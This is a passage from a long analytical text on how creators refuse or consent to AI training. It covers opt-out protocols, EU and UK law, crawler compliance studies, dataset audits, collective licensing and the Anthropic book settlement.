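Most creators never get a letter like the ones Cambridge and HarperCollins sent. If they object to AI training, they have to record their refusal somewhere and rely on developers to look for it. Developers gather web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find, so the most common refusals are instructions to crawlers. These instructions usually apply to a website and are set by whoever runs it, who may not have drawn the pictures on it.

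### Four ways to record a refusal

Robots.txt is a short text file at the top level of a website. Site owners have used it since 1994 to keep crawlers out of all or part of a site. Two lines are enough to refuse OpenAI's training crawler, one naming it (GPTBot) and the other disallowing every page. But the owner has to know the name of each crawler and add new ones as they appear. Disallowing all crawlers is simpler, but it also shuts out search engines. Hutiri and colleagues point out that rights holders can't always change the file, for example when their work is on somebody else's site.

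The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) lets a site owner refuse mining of a whole site or a single page without having to name crawlers. The refusal can also go in a file's metadata, so an illustrator could mark a picture before sending it to anyone, although the recipient could save a copy without the mark. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, finished the protocol in May 2024, but it isn't on track to become an official W3C standard. Hardly any websites use it. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled more than three million European websites and found TDMRep refusals on between one and 173 sites per country.

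The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, has been drafting a vocabulary called AI Preferences. It separates AI training from search and from other AI uses, so a site owner could refuse one and allow another. The vocabulary was still a draft when Hutiri and colleagues compared such proposals in April 2026. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, introduced a similar system called Content Signals in 2025, and some platforms already use it.

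A registry lists works instead of websites. The best known, the Do Not Train list run by the start-up Spawning, identifies images mainly by their web addresses. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) explains that Spawning gives developers software for checking copyright holders' preferences. It also describes the opt-out for The Stack, a collection of computer code. Programmers can ask for their own projects to be left out, and the organisers confirm each programmer's identity through an account on the code-sharing site GitHub. Few illustrators have a comparable way to prove that a drawing is theirs.

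| Method | What a refusal covers | Who can set it | Who has to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A website or part of it | Whoever runs the site | Crawler operators, by custom; model developers, under EU law |
| TDMRep | A site, page or file | Whoever runs the site or prepares the file | Model developers in the EU, if it counts as an appropriate form |
| AI Preferences draft | A site, page or file | Mostly whoever runs the site | Nobody until it is adopted |
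| Do Not Train list | A work, usually at one web address | Someone who claims the rights | Developers that choose to |

### An illustrator refuses and her publisher agrees

In another invented case, Ines illustrates a children's book about a fox. She shows the pictures on her own web page, and in 2024 she adds them to the Do Not Train list and blocks every AI crawler she has heard of. Her publisher also has the pictures on its website, where she can't change anything. In 2026 the publisher sells an AI developer a training licence for 800 picture books and sends the files directly.

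The developer isn't crawling, so it has no reason to read robots.txt. If it did consult the registry, it would probably find no match, because Ines registered web addresses and the publisher sent print files named after page numbers. An identifier calculated from the picture could solve that problem, though somebody would still have to check it against the registry. *Towards Best Practices* mentions one such identifier, the International Standard Content Code, which works for text, images, sound and video.

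The registry doesn't prevent this deal. *Towards Best Practices* groups Spawning's list with signals that depend on "voluntary compliance by the crawling party", and this deal involves no crawling. EU law doesn't prevent it either, because a reservation under Article 4 of the copyright directive only removes the text-mining exception, which a developer with a valid licence doesn't need. The licence could require the publisher to remove registered works before delivery, but the terms HarperCollins announced for its 2024 deal included no such requirement.

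The outcome therefore depends on Ines's contract. If she assigned her copyright, her registry entry probably has no legal effect on the deal. If she granted only the right to print and sell the book, the publisher could not license the pictures for training, so the developer's licence doesn't cover them. Her registry entry might then matter, because the developer could try to rely on the text-mining exception and Ines could answer that she had reserved her rights. She would first have to find out about the deal, and then persuade a court that a registry entry is a proper reservation.

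The same gap exists when a publisher refuses and its illustrators are willing. Ines might be happy to help train a model but be unable to override the block on her publisher's website. The publisher may not object to AI training either. If it hopes to sell training licences, it has a reason to stop developers from taking the same material for free.

### What EU law requires of developers

Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive requires rights holders to reserve their rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for works online. Countries have implemented this differently. According to Lawenda, Germany recognises only machine-readable refusals for online works, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia sets no particular form. A photographer who writes "no AI training" at the bottom of a web page may therefore have reserved her rights in Slovakia but not in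 Germany. A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while one in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3). The European Commission published a more detailed, voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Developers that sign it commit to following robots.txt when they crawl the web and to respecting other suitable machine-readable protocols. Following the code doesn't in itself amount to complying with copyright law. Its commitments on refusals concern crawling, so they don't apply to the files that Ines's publisher sent.

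In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which protocols developers should recognise. Lawenda reports that the Commission had published no list by October 2026. A central EU registry of refusals is also still only being studied. Cambridge University Press told the EU that current systems can't yet reliably keep protected works out of training, according to Research Information's *Cambridge urges licensing safeguards for training LLMs*. Mondaq's *European Parliament's new study on generative AI and copyright* describes a study for the Parliament that recommends clarifying or revising Article 4.

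A list of accepted opt-out protocols would help creators who now have to guess which one a judge will recognise, but not those who can't edit the website that hosts their work. Neither the list nor a registry would affect a licence granted by the rights holder.

### *Kneschke v. LAION*

The leading European case on refusals concerns a photograph that Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, offered through a stock agency whose website prohibited automated downloading. LAION, a non-profit, downloaded it while building a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* recounts.

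Kneschke lost in Hamburg in September 2024 and again on appeal on 10 December 2025. Both courts held that LAION could rely on an exception for scientific research, which comes from Article 3 of the directive. Article 3 has no opt-out, so a refusal makes no difference to a research organisation that qualifies. The appeal court also relied on the general text-mining exception, according to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*. A valid refusal would have counted under that exception, but *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals* (Preiss, 2025) reports that the court found the refusal in this case wasn't machine-readable. The lower court had suggested in passing that a refusal in ordinary language might qualify.

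The ruling on research doesn't let companies bypass refusals. LAION's dataset contains links to pictures, so a company that wants to train on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own legal basis to do so.

The agency wrote the refusal, but Lawenda notes that the appeal court attributed it to Kneschke because the agency was acting as a licensee under a contract. This is convenient for photographers, since an agency can refuse on behalf of thousands of them at once. But the law may then treat standard wording on an agency's website as a photographer's own decision, even if he has never read it and would have been happy for LAION to use the picture.

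Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the court's decision. The Hamburg rulings therefore do not settle what form a refusal must take.

### Britain drops its preferred option

In December 2024, the British government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU rule. Publishers and creators' groups objected strongly. The Open Markets Institute and several media organisations wrote in their *Response to the UK Intellectual Property Office’s Consultation* (2025) that the proposal "flips copyright on its head". They argued that a small news site can't keep track of the hundreds of AI crawlers.

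They also argued that opt-in would take rights holders less effort, because they would need to label only the works they wanted to offer. This is true for a novelist who wants to offer nothing, but opt-out takes less effort for a government department that is happy for anyone to use its 40,000 web pages. Which system takes less effort overall therefore depends on how many rights holders are willing to offer their works, although the surveys suggest that, among writers at least, the objectors would save the most effort under opt-in.

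In March 2026 the British government reported to Parliament that it no longer preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, but it did not choose a replacement. The law still has an exception for non-commercial research but none for commercial training.

### Whether crawlers obey

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of compliance, on one of their university's busy websites. They changed the site's robots.txt file every two weeks, from almost no restrictions to a near-total ban that allowed most crawlers to request only the robots.txt file. They recorded what share of each crawler's requests obeyed the rules.

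The crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon obeyed the ban completely. PerplexityBot scored 20% for compliance, Applebot 4%, and Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, 3%. Apple had publicly promised that its crawler would respect robots.txt, while Perplexity and ByteDance had not. When the file allowed access to one folder and blocked the rest, only 31% of requests from OpenAI's GPTBot complied. An illustrator who wants search engines and chatbots to find her contact page but not her gallery would rely on that kind of partial ban.

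These scores rely on crawlers' self-reported names. An impostor using the name Applebot lowers Apple's score, and a scraper that gives no name gets no score. Kim and colleagues found that 15 of the 47 crawlers in the near-total ban never requested the robots.txt file during that stage, so they may not have received the new rules. The results come from one site in early 2025, and companies can change their crawlers at any time. Still, the results are consistent with a smaller experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, in which seven AI crawlers visited a site. The six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so, while Bytespider, whose operator had made no such promise, ignored the file.

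A refusal in robots.txt works against several of the largest developers when they crawl the site themselves. But they may get a picture from a dataset someone else collected, or from a copy on a site that doesn't refuse crawlers.

### What audits of websites and datasets found

Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind three large collections of training text in 2024. Among the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, 26.5% had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample, according to Lawenda. In one collection, C4, Longpre and colleagues found that new restrictions had closed off about 5% of all the text within a year, and more than a quarter of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Many site owners therefore refuse in legal language that crawlers usually can't read, and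 this kind of refusal failed in Hamburg.

Lawenda's October 2026 study covers far more ordinary websites. It examined 3,445,751 working sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Of these, 45,837 (1.3%) refused AI training, with national rates ranging from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic.

The Czech figure mostly reflects one company's settings rather than stronger objections among Czech site owners than German ones. Shoptet, which hosts online shops, has a preselected setting that allows search engines and refuses AI training. The refusal appeared on most of the shops Lawenda sampled between August and September 2026, apparently in a single software update. It accounts for 78% of the Czech refusals, and without it the national rate would be 0.84%. A shop owner who uses Shoptet may have refused AI training without knowing that the setting exists. Across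 the five countries, preselected settings were active on between 60% and 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners had to switch on were active on 2.1% at most. This fits what the pension studies found about defaults.

Studies can also undercount refusals because of the lists of websites they use. Lawenda took most of the addresses from Common Crawl, whose crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block that crawler tend to be missing. In a random sample from the official Slovak register of web addresses, 4.3% of working sites refused, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list. Measuring refusals with such a list would therefore miss about a third of them.

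Refusals are also lost when images are collected into datasets. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions. They searched the captions, text visible in the images and file metadata for copyright notices, and estimated that at least 122 million English-language samples had one. They also checked a random sample of 955 images by eye and found watermarks on 106, or about 11%. Of the images from the 50 largest sources, 60% came from websites whose terms prohibit scraping.

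A copyright notice is weak evidence of a refusal, because it identifies who claims the work but doesn't mention AI. A watermark may belong to a stock agency that would happily sell a training licence. The scraping terms are clearer, but website operators wrote them, possibly to protect their servers or sales rather than the wishes of people who posted pictures. Lee and colleagues deliberately treat whoever put an image on a web page as its owner, because the real owner is so difficult to trace.

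CommonPool makes the problem worse because it records the address of each image file but not of the page where the image appeared, and the file is often on a different server. Pinterest, for example, delivers pictures from pinimg.com. If a fan pins one of Ines's foxes, a developer that checks the picture's address will find Pinterest's rules instead of hers.

### Apertus applies refusals to old copies

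A robots.txt file normally affects only future visits. If a blogger blocked AI crawlers in 2024, developers can still download the copy of her posts that Common Crawl made in 2016. The Swiss public research institutions that built the language model Apertus tried to apply such refusals to pages already collected. *Apertus: Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs*, cited here as *Apertus* (2025), explains that they fetched each website's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025 and, if it blocked AI training, removed the site's pages from all their data going back to 2013.

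This is closer to what a refusal usually means, since few people who object to AI training object only to training on their future posts. But the developers treated text as usable if they couldn't obtain a robots.txt file. If a blogger took her whole site offline, there would be no file to obtain, and her old posts could stay in the training data.

The developers kept the rule for a later version that also uses images. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that removing sites with a known refusal cut about 2% of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages and pictures. Keeping only sites in the developers' database of robots.txt files would have cut about 96%. Most of the difference comes from sites whose wishes the developers didn't know, which they chose to keep. For some datasets, they had only the address of an image-hosting service. They recorded that they couldn't apply website refusals there,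 and declined to treat the hosting service as the pictures' owner.

Apertus shows that a developer can honour refusals retroactively if it does so before training, but this is not evidence that the remaining 98% of MINT-1T came from people who agreed to its use in training.

### What a low opt-out rate means

Even if only 1.3% of websites refuse, that doesn't show that nearly everyone is content, because some creators may not know how to refuse, may be unable to do it for every copy of their work, or may not find it worth the trouble. In a 2025 study, *Somesite I Used to Crawl*, Enze Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many artists didn't know about them or couldn't set them up.

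Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 out of 100 illustrators object to training. If 30% of those 80 have heard of a registry, that leaves 24. If half of the 24 can identify their pictures in the form it requires, and half of those get round to doing it, six will register. The developer sees a 6% opt-out rate even though 80% object, because each step reduces the number who register without changing anyone's mind.

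A count of refusals can overstate or understate how many people object to AI training, depending on who set the refusals, so the opt-out rate is not a reliable minimum. Some of Shoptet's customers, for example, would probably allow AI training if anyone asked, and a few might be annoyed to learn that their shop had refused it.

Comparisons between groups have similar problems. Popular websites in Lawenda's study refused between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. Their owners may object more, but they are also more likely to employ someone who knows what robots.txt is, and their content may be worth more to developers. The owner of a small shop may have decided not to refuse because she wants chatbots to recommend the shop. A small but growing number of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers, according to earlier research that *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) summarises. Such an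 invitation is much better evidence of willingness than an empty robots.txt file, at least if the site's owner wrote the invitation and made the work.

The rate is a fairly good measure of how much material a developer gives up by respecting refusals. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the websites that had refused by January 2025, and found only minimal differences in performance. So developers can't easily claim that respecting those refusals would have ruined their models. But the difference was small partly because so few people had refused, and it could grow if more platforms copied Shoptet.

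## Consent given by unions, collecting societies and class actions

An illustrator acting alone has to find every registry and every copy of her drawings to object to AI training. A union or collecting society can object for thousands of people in one letter. It can also agree to a deal on their behalf, and they may learn about it as late as Marta did.

Three questions help to decide whether a representative's agreement counts as the creators' consent. Did the creators give the representative power over this use (its mandate)? Could they learn the terms before the deal bound them? Can they leave the deal without losing more than the fee?

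### Four ways to agree for a group

With an individual mandate, each creator authorises a society to license her work. With a majority vote, the result also binds members who voted no. Under extended collective licensing, which began in the Nordic countries, a society that represents many creators of one kind of work signs a licence, and the law extends it to creators who never joined, unless they object. Under a compulsory licence, the law permits the use in return for payment, and creators cannot refuse.

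| Arrangement | Where the mandate comes from | What a creator can learn first | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual mandate | Each creator | Whatever the society explains | Don't sign, or withdraw |
| Majority vote | Members, or workers who elected the union | The terms, if the vote is on a finished deal | Leave the group, which may mean leaving the job |
| Extended collective licence | Members for themselves, the legislature for everyone else | Public notices | Object |
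| Compulsory licence | The legislature | The law | None |

An individual mandate looks the safest of these, but many predate generative AI. A songwriter who joined a society in 1995 may have given it control over all copying of her songs. If so, her membership form has the same weakness as Marta's 2012 agreement. She has better options for withdrawing than Marta had, because a 2014 EU directive lets members withdraw particular categories of rights from a society while remaining members for the rest.

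### What collecting societies offer

In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). Its first customer was a start-up called Songfox. Developers pay partly through a share of their revenue and must use software that tries to trace a generated song to the works that influenced it. STIM represents songwriters and music publishers, so its licence covers compositions. A developer that wants to train on recordings also needs permission from their owner, usually a label.

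In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells copying licences to schools and businesses, has announced a training licence for text. It works with ALCS and a sister body for publishers. In ALCS's own survey, 81% of writers said they would join a collective scheme that paid them, but only 48% said they would back a training licence. It matters whether such a scheme includes a book when only the author or only the publisher agrees. If the publisher's agreement is enough, a novel can be included even though its author never granted training rights to anyone. If both must agree, books will be held up, as Cambridge's multi-author titles were.

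Publishers' Licensing Services argues in *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) that collective licensing could give its publisher members greater control over how AI companies use their content. It cautiously calls this "a possible route", though the scheme's backers also describe it as workable and scalable.

A 2025 survey of EU governments, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, found that collective licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU". A voluntary scheme includes only people who have heard of it and signed up, and small creators often lack the time to do so. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called for more voluntary collective agreements, organised by sector, but its resolution doesn't oblige anyone to sign one.

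Extended licensing would fill the gap by including everyone who stays silent. EU law already allows it if the society is representative, treats non-members equally, publicises the licence and lets them opt out easily at any time. Spain's culture ministry proposed using it for AI training in late 2024, but withdrew the plan in January 2025 after creators' groups objected. For non-members, extended licensing is an opt-out scheme with a better administrator, and their silence is no better evidence of agreement than it was at Johns Hopkins.

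There is also an economic objection. In *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing*, Roy Kaufman of the Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, argues that training generally requires the author's express consent. He cites the copyright advocate Neil Turkewitz, who thinks a training licence might be "a single transaction that exhausts the entire value of the underlying work". On that view, extended licences suit minor uses such as photocopying a chapter, and training is too important for them. This is plausible for a specialist legal database that a developer wants to replace. It is much less so for one picture of a ferry landing, whose contribution to a training set is worth a few cents. (Kaufman's employer sells voluntary collective licences, so it would lose business to most of the alternatives he rejects.)

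### What unions have bargained for

When *Le Monde* licensed its journalism to OpenAI in 2024, its journalists were entitled to part of the money. A 2019 French law gives press publishers a right to payment when online services reuse their articles, and requires the publishers to pass on a fair share to their journalists. The law leaves the size of the share to collective bargaining, and *Le Monde* and its unions settled on 25%.

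The unions had a good mandate, since French staff elect their union representatives and a company agreement covers both members and non-members. But the unions bargained over how to divide the money, while management decided whether to license the articles. The 25% share does not let a reporter who objects to AI training keep her work out. She is still better off than reporters at papers that signed similar deals and announced no share.

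The 2023 Hollywood contracts, which ran until mid-2026, left the question of AI training mostly unresolved. The Writers Guild of America and the studios didn't agree on whether studios may train AI on scripts, so the guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids it. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, won a requirement that studios get consent from, and pay, any particular actor they digitally replicate. This protects actors' likenesses but doesn't give them a general right to keep their performances out of training data.

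Members voted on these terms, and about 99% of the writers who voted approved them. Among performers, 78% voted yes on a turnout of 38%, so roughly 30% of those eligible approved the contract. The contract also bound the rest, because American labour law makes the union the sole representative of everyone in the bargaining unit. Resigning from the union wouldn't have released an actor from its terms.

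A ratification vote is also weak evidence of performers' views on AI. The performers voted on a single package that also covered wages, streaming payments and the end of a long strike, so an actor who strongly opposed the AI clauses but needed to get back to work had good reason to vote yes.

### India's proposed compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's commerce ministry proposed letting AI developers train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access. Developers would pay royalties once they earn money from the model, at a rate set by a government-appointed body. A new central organisation would collect the royalties and distribute them through the collecting societies. Creators could claim payment but could not withhold their work. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked instead for a text-mining exception with an opt-out.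 The plan went out for public comment and would need legislation to take effect.

Under this plan, a novelist in Kolkata who would refuse any sum is treated the same as one who would gladly accept. Developers would pay for their training data without anyone having agreed to its use. That may be a fair bargain. Fagan (2026) describes the problem of training data as preserving developers' access without undermining the incentive to produce new work, and a compulsory licence could do well by that standard without creators' consent.

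International copyright law may be an obstacle. The Berne Convention allows exceptions only in "certain special cases" that neither conflict with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm its author's interests. According to a Wolters Kluwer article, a licence narrow enough to meet these conditions would give developers little legal certainty, while one broad enough to be useful to them would probably not meet the conditions. The article also identifies a milder option, in which creators have to license through a society and the society, rather than the creator, may refuse a developer.

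### The Anthropic settlement

The largest group of people to have agreed to anything about AI and copyright did so in a lawsuit that was mainly about piracy. Judge Alsup ruled that training was fair use, but Anthropic still faced a trial over the millions of books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, and it settled for $1.5 billion.

In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A settlement binds every member of the class who doesn't opt out by a deadline. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, approves a settlement covering 482,460 listed books. Owners opted out in time for 1,802 of them. By mid-April, someone had filed a claim for 440,490, or 91.3%. The settlement also bound the owners of the remaining 40,000 or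 so books, who had neither claimed nor opted out.

The claims rate counts books, so it doesn't show how many authors filed a claim. One claim per book is enough, and it may have come from the publisher. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), a post on a blog that warns writers about bad deals, mentions an author who missed the deadline but whose publisher had probably filed. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, a lawyer for Anthropic says that over 91% of "authors and publishers covered by the settlement" have claimed their share, which the court's figure doesn't establish.

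No author had given the three lead plaintiffs a mandate, so the judge's supervision had to stand in for one. Class members got far better information than Marta did. The administrator sent notices by post or email, without their bouncing, to 506,194 potential class members, who together accounted for 99.5% of the books. Some notices still failed to inform the people who received them. An author named Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, couldn't understand hers, and a stroke then delayed her reply. The judge let her and her co-author opt out late, but refused the same request from Donald Passman, a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer, who asked in June after the administrator had posted him three notices.

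Publishers could also give authors confusing information. The textbook authors' association TAA objected to an email that the academic publisher Sage had sent its authors about claims, and withdrew its court motion only after Sage promised to send a corrected email (Publishers Weekly's *Sage Publishing Agrees to Send New Email to Authors*).

In theory, authors could easily opt out of the settlement until 9 February 2026. Those who did gave up about $3,000 and kept the right to sue Anthropic individually, which few novelists can afford to do. The low number of opt-outs is therefore good evidence that most people who considered opting out preferred the money to a lawsuit, but not that they approved of what Anthropic had done.

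#### What class members gave up

The settlement ends claims about Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books, including copying them as input for AI. Class members keep any claims about what Anthropic's models produce or about conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic has to destroy the pirated files. It told the court that none of them were in the training data of its commercially released models.

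The settlement does not license training. If Anthropic wants to train its next model on one of these books, it must still get a licence or rely on fair use. The ruling that training was fair use bound only the authors who brought the case. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that Alsup certified the wider class only for piracy claims. Authors who took the payment accepted compensation for past conduct, so a developer cannot cite it as permission to train.

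An earlier settlement, proposed by Google and the Authors Guild over Google's book scanning, would have licensed future uses of books, with a registry to oversee the licensing. The Los Angeles Times' *Journalist, freelance and sci-fi authors groups take aim at Google book settlement* (2010) reports writers' groups' complaints that the deal favoured current authors over those whose books were out of print and that its terms were poorly explained. About 6,800 people opted out. In 2011 a judge rejected the deal, largely because it would have let Google sell books in future unless their copyright owners objected. The judge suggested an opt-in version.

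The law professors Nguyen and Porter still see class settlements as perhaps the best chance to set up a licensing system. They would require an opt-out and attribution to human authors, and would bar developers from widening the licence on their own. The opt-out would not have satisfied the judge in the Google case, and he had a point. An author who never responds to a settlement over past infringement gives up one claim, but if the settlement also licenses future use, she could lose control of her book for years.

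#### Dividing $3,100

Divided among all the listed books, $1.5 billion comes to $3,109 each before lawyers' fees and costs, which matches the $3,100 that Veltman (2026) reports for NPR. But only books with valid claims share the fund, and dividing it among the 440,490 books claimed by April gives $3,405 each before those deductions. Owners who did not respond therefore lost their claims and slightly raised everyone else's payment.

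For trade and university-press books, the default split gives half to the author's side and half to the publisher's. Two co-authors would get about $775 each before costs. Authors who are sole owners of the rights, for example because they self-published, get the full amount.

Many authors asked why publishers should get any of the money, since most contracts never gave publishers training rights. Publishers get a share because the money compensates for piracy. An exclusive licence to publish a book makes the publisher the legal owner of that right, while an author who earns royalties is its "beneficial" owner. The class included both. A publisher can therefore collect half of this payment for a novel that it has no power to license for training.

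Textbooks have no default split. Many educational publishers argue that the author's share should match the royalty rate, so an author on 10% would get about $310 and the publisher $2,800. A writer of several *For Dummies* guides said in a comment on Writer Beware that Wiley had claimed 90% after classing the series as educational, although ordinary bookshops sell it. Macmillan cut its claim on educational works to 50%, according to TAA's *Good News Update*.

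#### Books that had gone out of print

In September 2026 the administrator showed claimants what others had claimed for the same books. Many authors found publishers asking for 50% or 100% on titles whose rights had returned to the author years before, and one author counted 16 such titles. Writer Beware suspects poor records more than greed. HarperCollins corrected its claims, and the head of Kensington blamed a misunderstanding over a bulk form.

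Better record-keeping won't settle every case. Many contracts return the rights to an out-of-print book only if the author asks, and plenty of authors never did, so the publisher still holds the rights to a book it stopped selling long ago. The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) says the Guild has asked publishers to give up claims on books with no sales in over ten years. It also warns that the publisher may have a valid claim to half of the settlement payment if the rights returned to the author after 10 August 2022, the later of the two download dates.

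Disputes that the parties can't resolve go to a court-appointed special master, whose decision is final. The administrator scheduled the first payments for the week of 23 November 2026 and held back the money for disputed books.

The mistakes also matter for training licences. Publishers had a strong reason to get these claims right and a public list to check them against, but many still claimed books they no longer controlled. A developer that buys a licence for a publisher's whole back catalogue has to trust the same records, and authors will have no portal where they can check what the publisher has claimed.

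### Bargaining power and the people it binds

Part of the practical case for collective consent is that it requires far fewer agreements. If 100,000 songwriters each negotiated with 20 developers, they would need two million agreements. With one collecting society acting for all of them, they would need 100,000 mandates and 20 licences. In *Collective Management*, Gervais and Finlay (2026) call such societies "uniquely equipped" to help creators and publishers earn money from their rights. They make this argument on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, itself a licensing organisation, but the reduction in agreements does not depend on the source.

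Collective licensing also offers bargaining power. One photographer's refusal has no effect on a model, so she can ask for very little, but if every photographer refused together, a developer would have to make an offer. Voluntary societies rarely have that much power, because developers can deal directly with a large publisher or stock library instead. They gain power as they cover more of the market, and the quickest way to cover more is to include people who never agreed. Extended and compulsory licences therefore achieve complete coverage by giving up the individual agreement that a consent label is supposed to certify.

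In February 2024, Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, called collective licensing a seeming compromise that Congress would have to develop, and said her "greatest doubts" were about its feasibility (RightsTech, *Copyright and AI*, 2024). She argues that earlier schemes covered particular works and uses that exploited their expression, and that training doesn't exploit expression. The law professor Matthew Sag likewise argues that collective compensation can't work at the scale of the internet.

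STIM's licence only partly answers Samuelson's doubts, since it covers one kind of work whose owners are mostly on file. The Anthropic settlement suggests that finding and paying owners can be expensive for other kinds of work. Its administrator expected to spend about $15 million on this, or $31 a book, even though every book had a registration number and a standard book identifier. An annual scheme could spread its costs and would get cheaper with practice. But Freepik's pictures earned only two to four cents each, and most web pages have no registered owner. So collective licensing looks feasible for songs and books, but Samuelson's doubts still seem right for the open web.

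Dissenters have the most obvious complaint. A songwriter who loses a vote can reasonably accept the result if she joined the society knowing it would make such decisions, and if she can withdraw her songs before they are delivered. If she can't withdraw them, her songs are licensed with the majority's consent but without hers.

Conflict within a representative body is harder to see from outside. For years VG Wort, the German society for writers and publishers, passed up to half of some copying payments to publishers. Martin Vogel, an author and member, sued, and in 2016 Germany's highest civil court ruled that the society had no right to give publishers this share of authors' money. European and German lawmakers later restored a publishers' share. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the lead plaintiffs were all authors or their companies. Judge Alsup remarked that the absence of publishers "might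 be a problem", but thought the division of the money was mostly a side issue. By the following September, authors were arguing mainly about that division.

Publishers and authors can agree that developers should pay and still disagree about whether to license at all. A publisher with 10,000 old titles gains from almost any deal, while a novelist with one book in the catalogue may care more about what the model will write than about the payment. If both belong to the same society, a single board vote can't show which of them consented.

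## Consent rules proposed for AI developers

A developer that wants to claim consent for its training data needs a rule about whose agreement it must have, and for what. Most of the rules that researchers, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed are versions of these four:

1. A developer may train on a work if the rights holder has licensed it for training.
2. A developer may train on a work only if the rights holder has licensed it and the creator has also opted in.
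3. A developer must pay creators for training on their work, and any creator may refuse.
4. Creators or rights holders set conditions on how a model may use their work, and the developer checks those conditions every time somebody uses the model.

Each rule would have had a different result for Marta's photograph of the ferry landing. If a licence were enough, the 2023 deal would stand. If Marta had to opt in, the stock company would have had to ask her and leave the picture out unless she agreed. If she had a right to be paid and to refuse, she could have kept the picture out of training while still selling it, or left it in and collected a share. If she could set conditions, she might have let schools, but not advertising agencies, generate pictures based on hers.

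### A licence from the rights holder

Fairly Trained certifies developers under this rule. The rule is the easiest to follow because one contract can cover a whole library, but it does not help creators who weren't told about the deal beforehand.

The philosopher James McIntyre defends a similar rule for the web by comparing a website to an art gallery. A gallery may ban photography, so a website's owner may ban AI crawlers, and artists can negotiate with the owner for that protection. In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, Bozenhard (2026) objects that only a few famous artists have leverage over a prestigious gallery, and the same is true of large platforms. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to refuse. An illustrator who finds clients through Instagram can leave, but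 she would lose her audience.

Another problem with the gallery comparison is that a gallery can protect a painter by banning photography, but its right to do so doesn't establish a right to allow photography on the painter's behalf. If it sells permission to photograph every painting, it may be acting against the painter's wishes. A training licence needs a right to give permission on the creator's behalf.

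Bozenhard would base creators' rights on what he calls inspirational responsibility. We can praise or blame a novelist for how she borrows from Homer, or ask her to justify it, but we can't do this with a model. He thinks this difference could justify restricting AI training without restricting human learning. An obvious objection is that the developer can answer for what it copied. Bozenhard suggests that responsibility might then be spread among too many people, but that isn't very convincing when one company chose the training set. He acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out what legal right would follow.

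### The creator's own opt-in

Brand, Carrera and colleagues, who surveyed MIT Press's authors, recommend that academic publishers make book licensing opt-in by default, at least until the long-term effects are clearer. They also recommend short deals that publishers renegotiate at fixed intervals, such as every two years, and want publishers to compare AI companies on climate impact, public benefit and the price of access before choosing a partner. An earlier proposal, *A Pathway Towards Responsible AI Generated Content* (2023), combined consent before training with a reward each time somebody queries the model.

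Employers could ask their employees for consent. Most of the creative workers Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted to be told about AI training in the employment contract when starting a new job, or by email or in a meeting if their conditions changed. They also wanted to know whether the company would keep their work after they left.

Under an opt-in rule, the intermediary has to spend staff time contacting creators and leave out every work whose creator doesn't reply. Cambridge University Press has shown that a publisher can manage this, but a developer training on billions of web pages could not write to everyone. Even well-informed authors who opt in are agreeing to a wide range of uses, because they have little control over what people later ask the model to write.

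### Payment and a right to refuse

In its March 2026 resolution on copyright and AI, the European Parliament called for developers to pay creators and let them opt out. Shutterstock already does something similar, paying contributors through a fund and letting them opt out through an account setting. A platform that has to pay creators gives up a share of its AI revenue and may change its prices in response.

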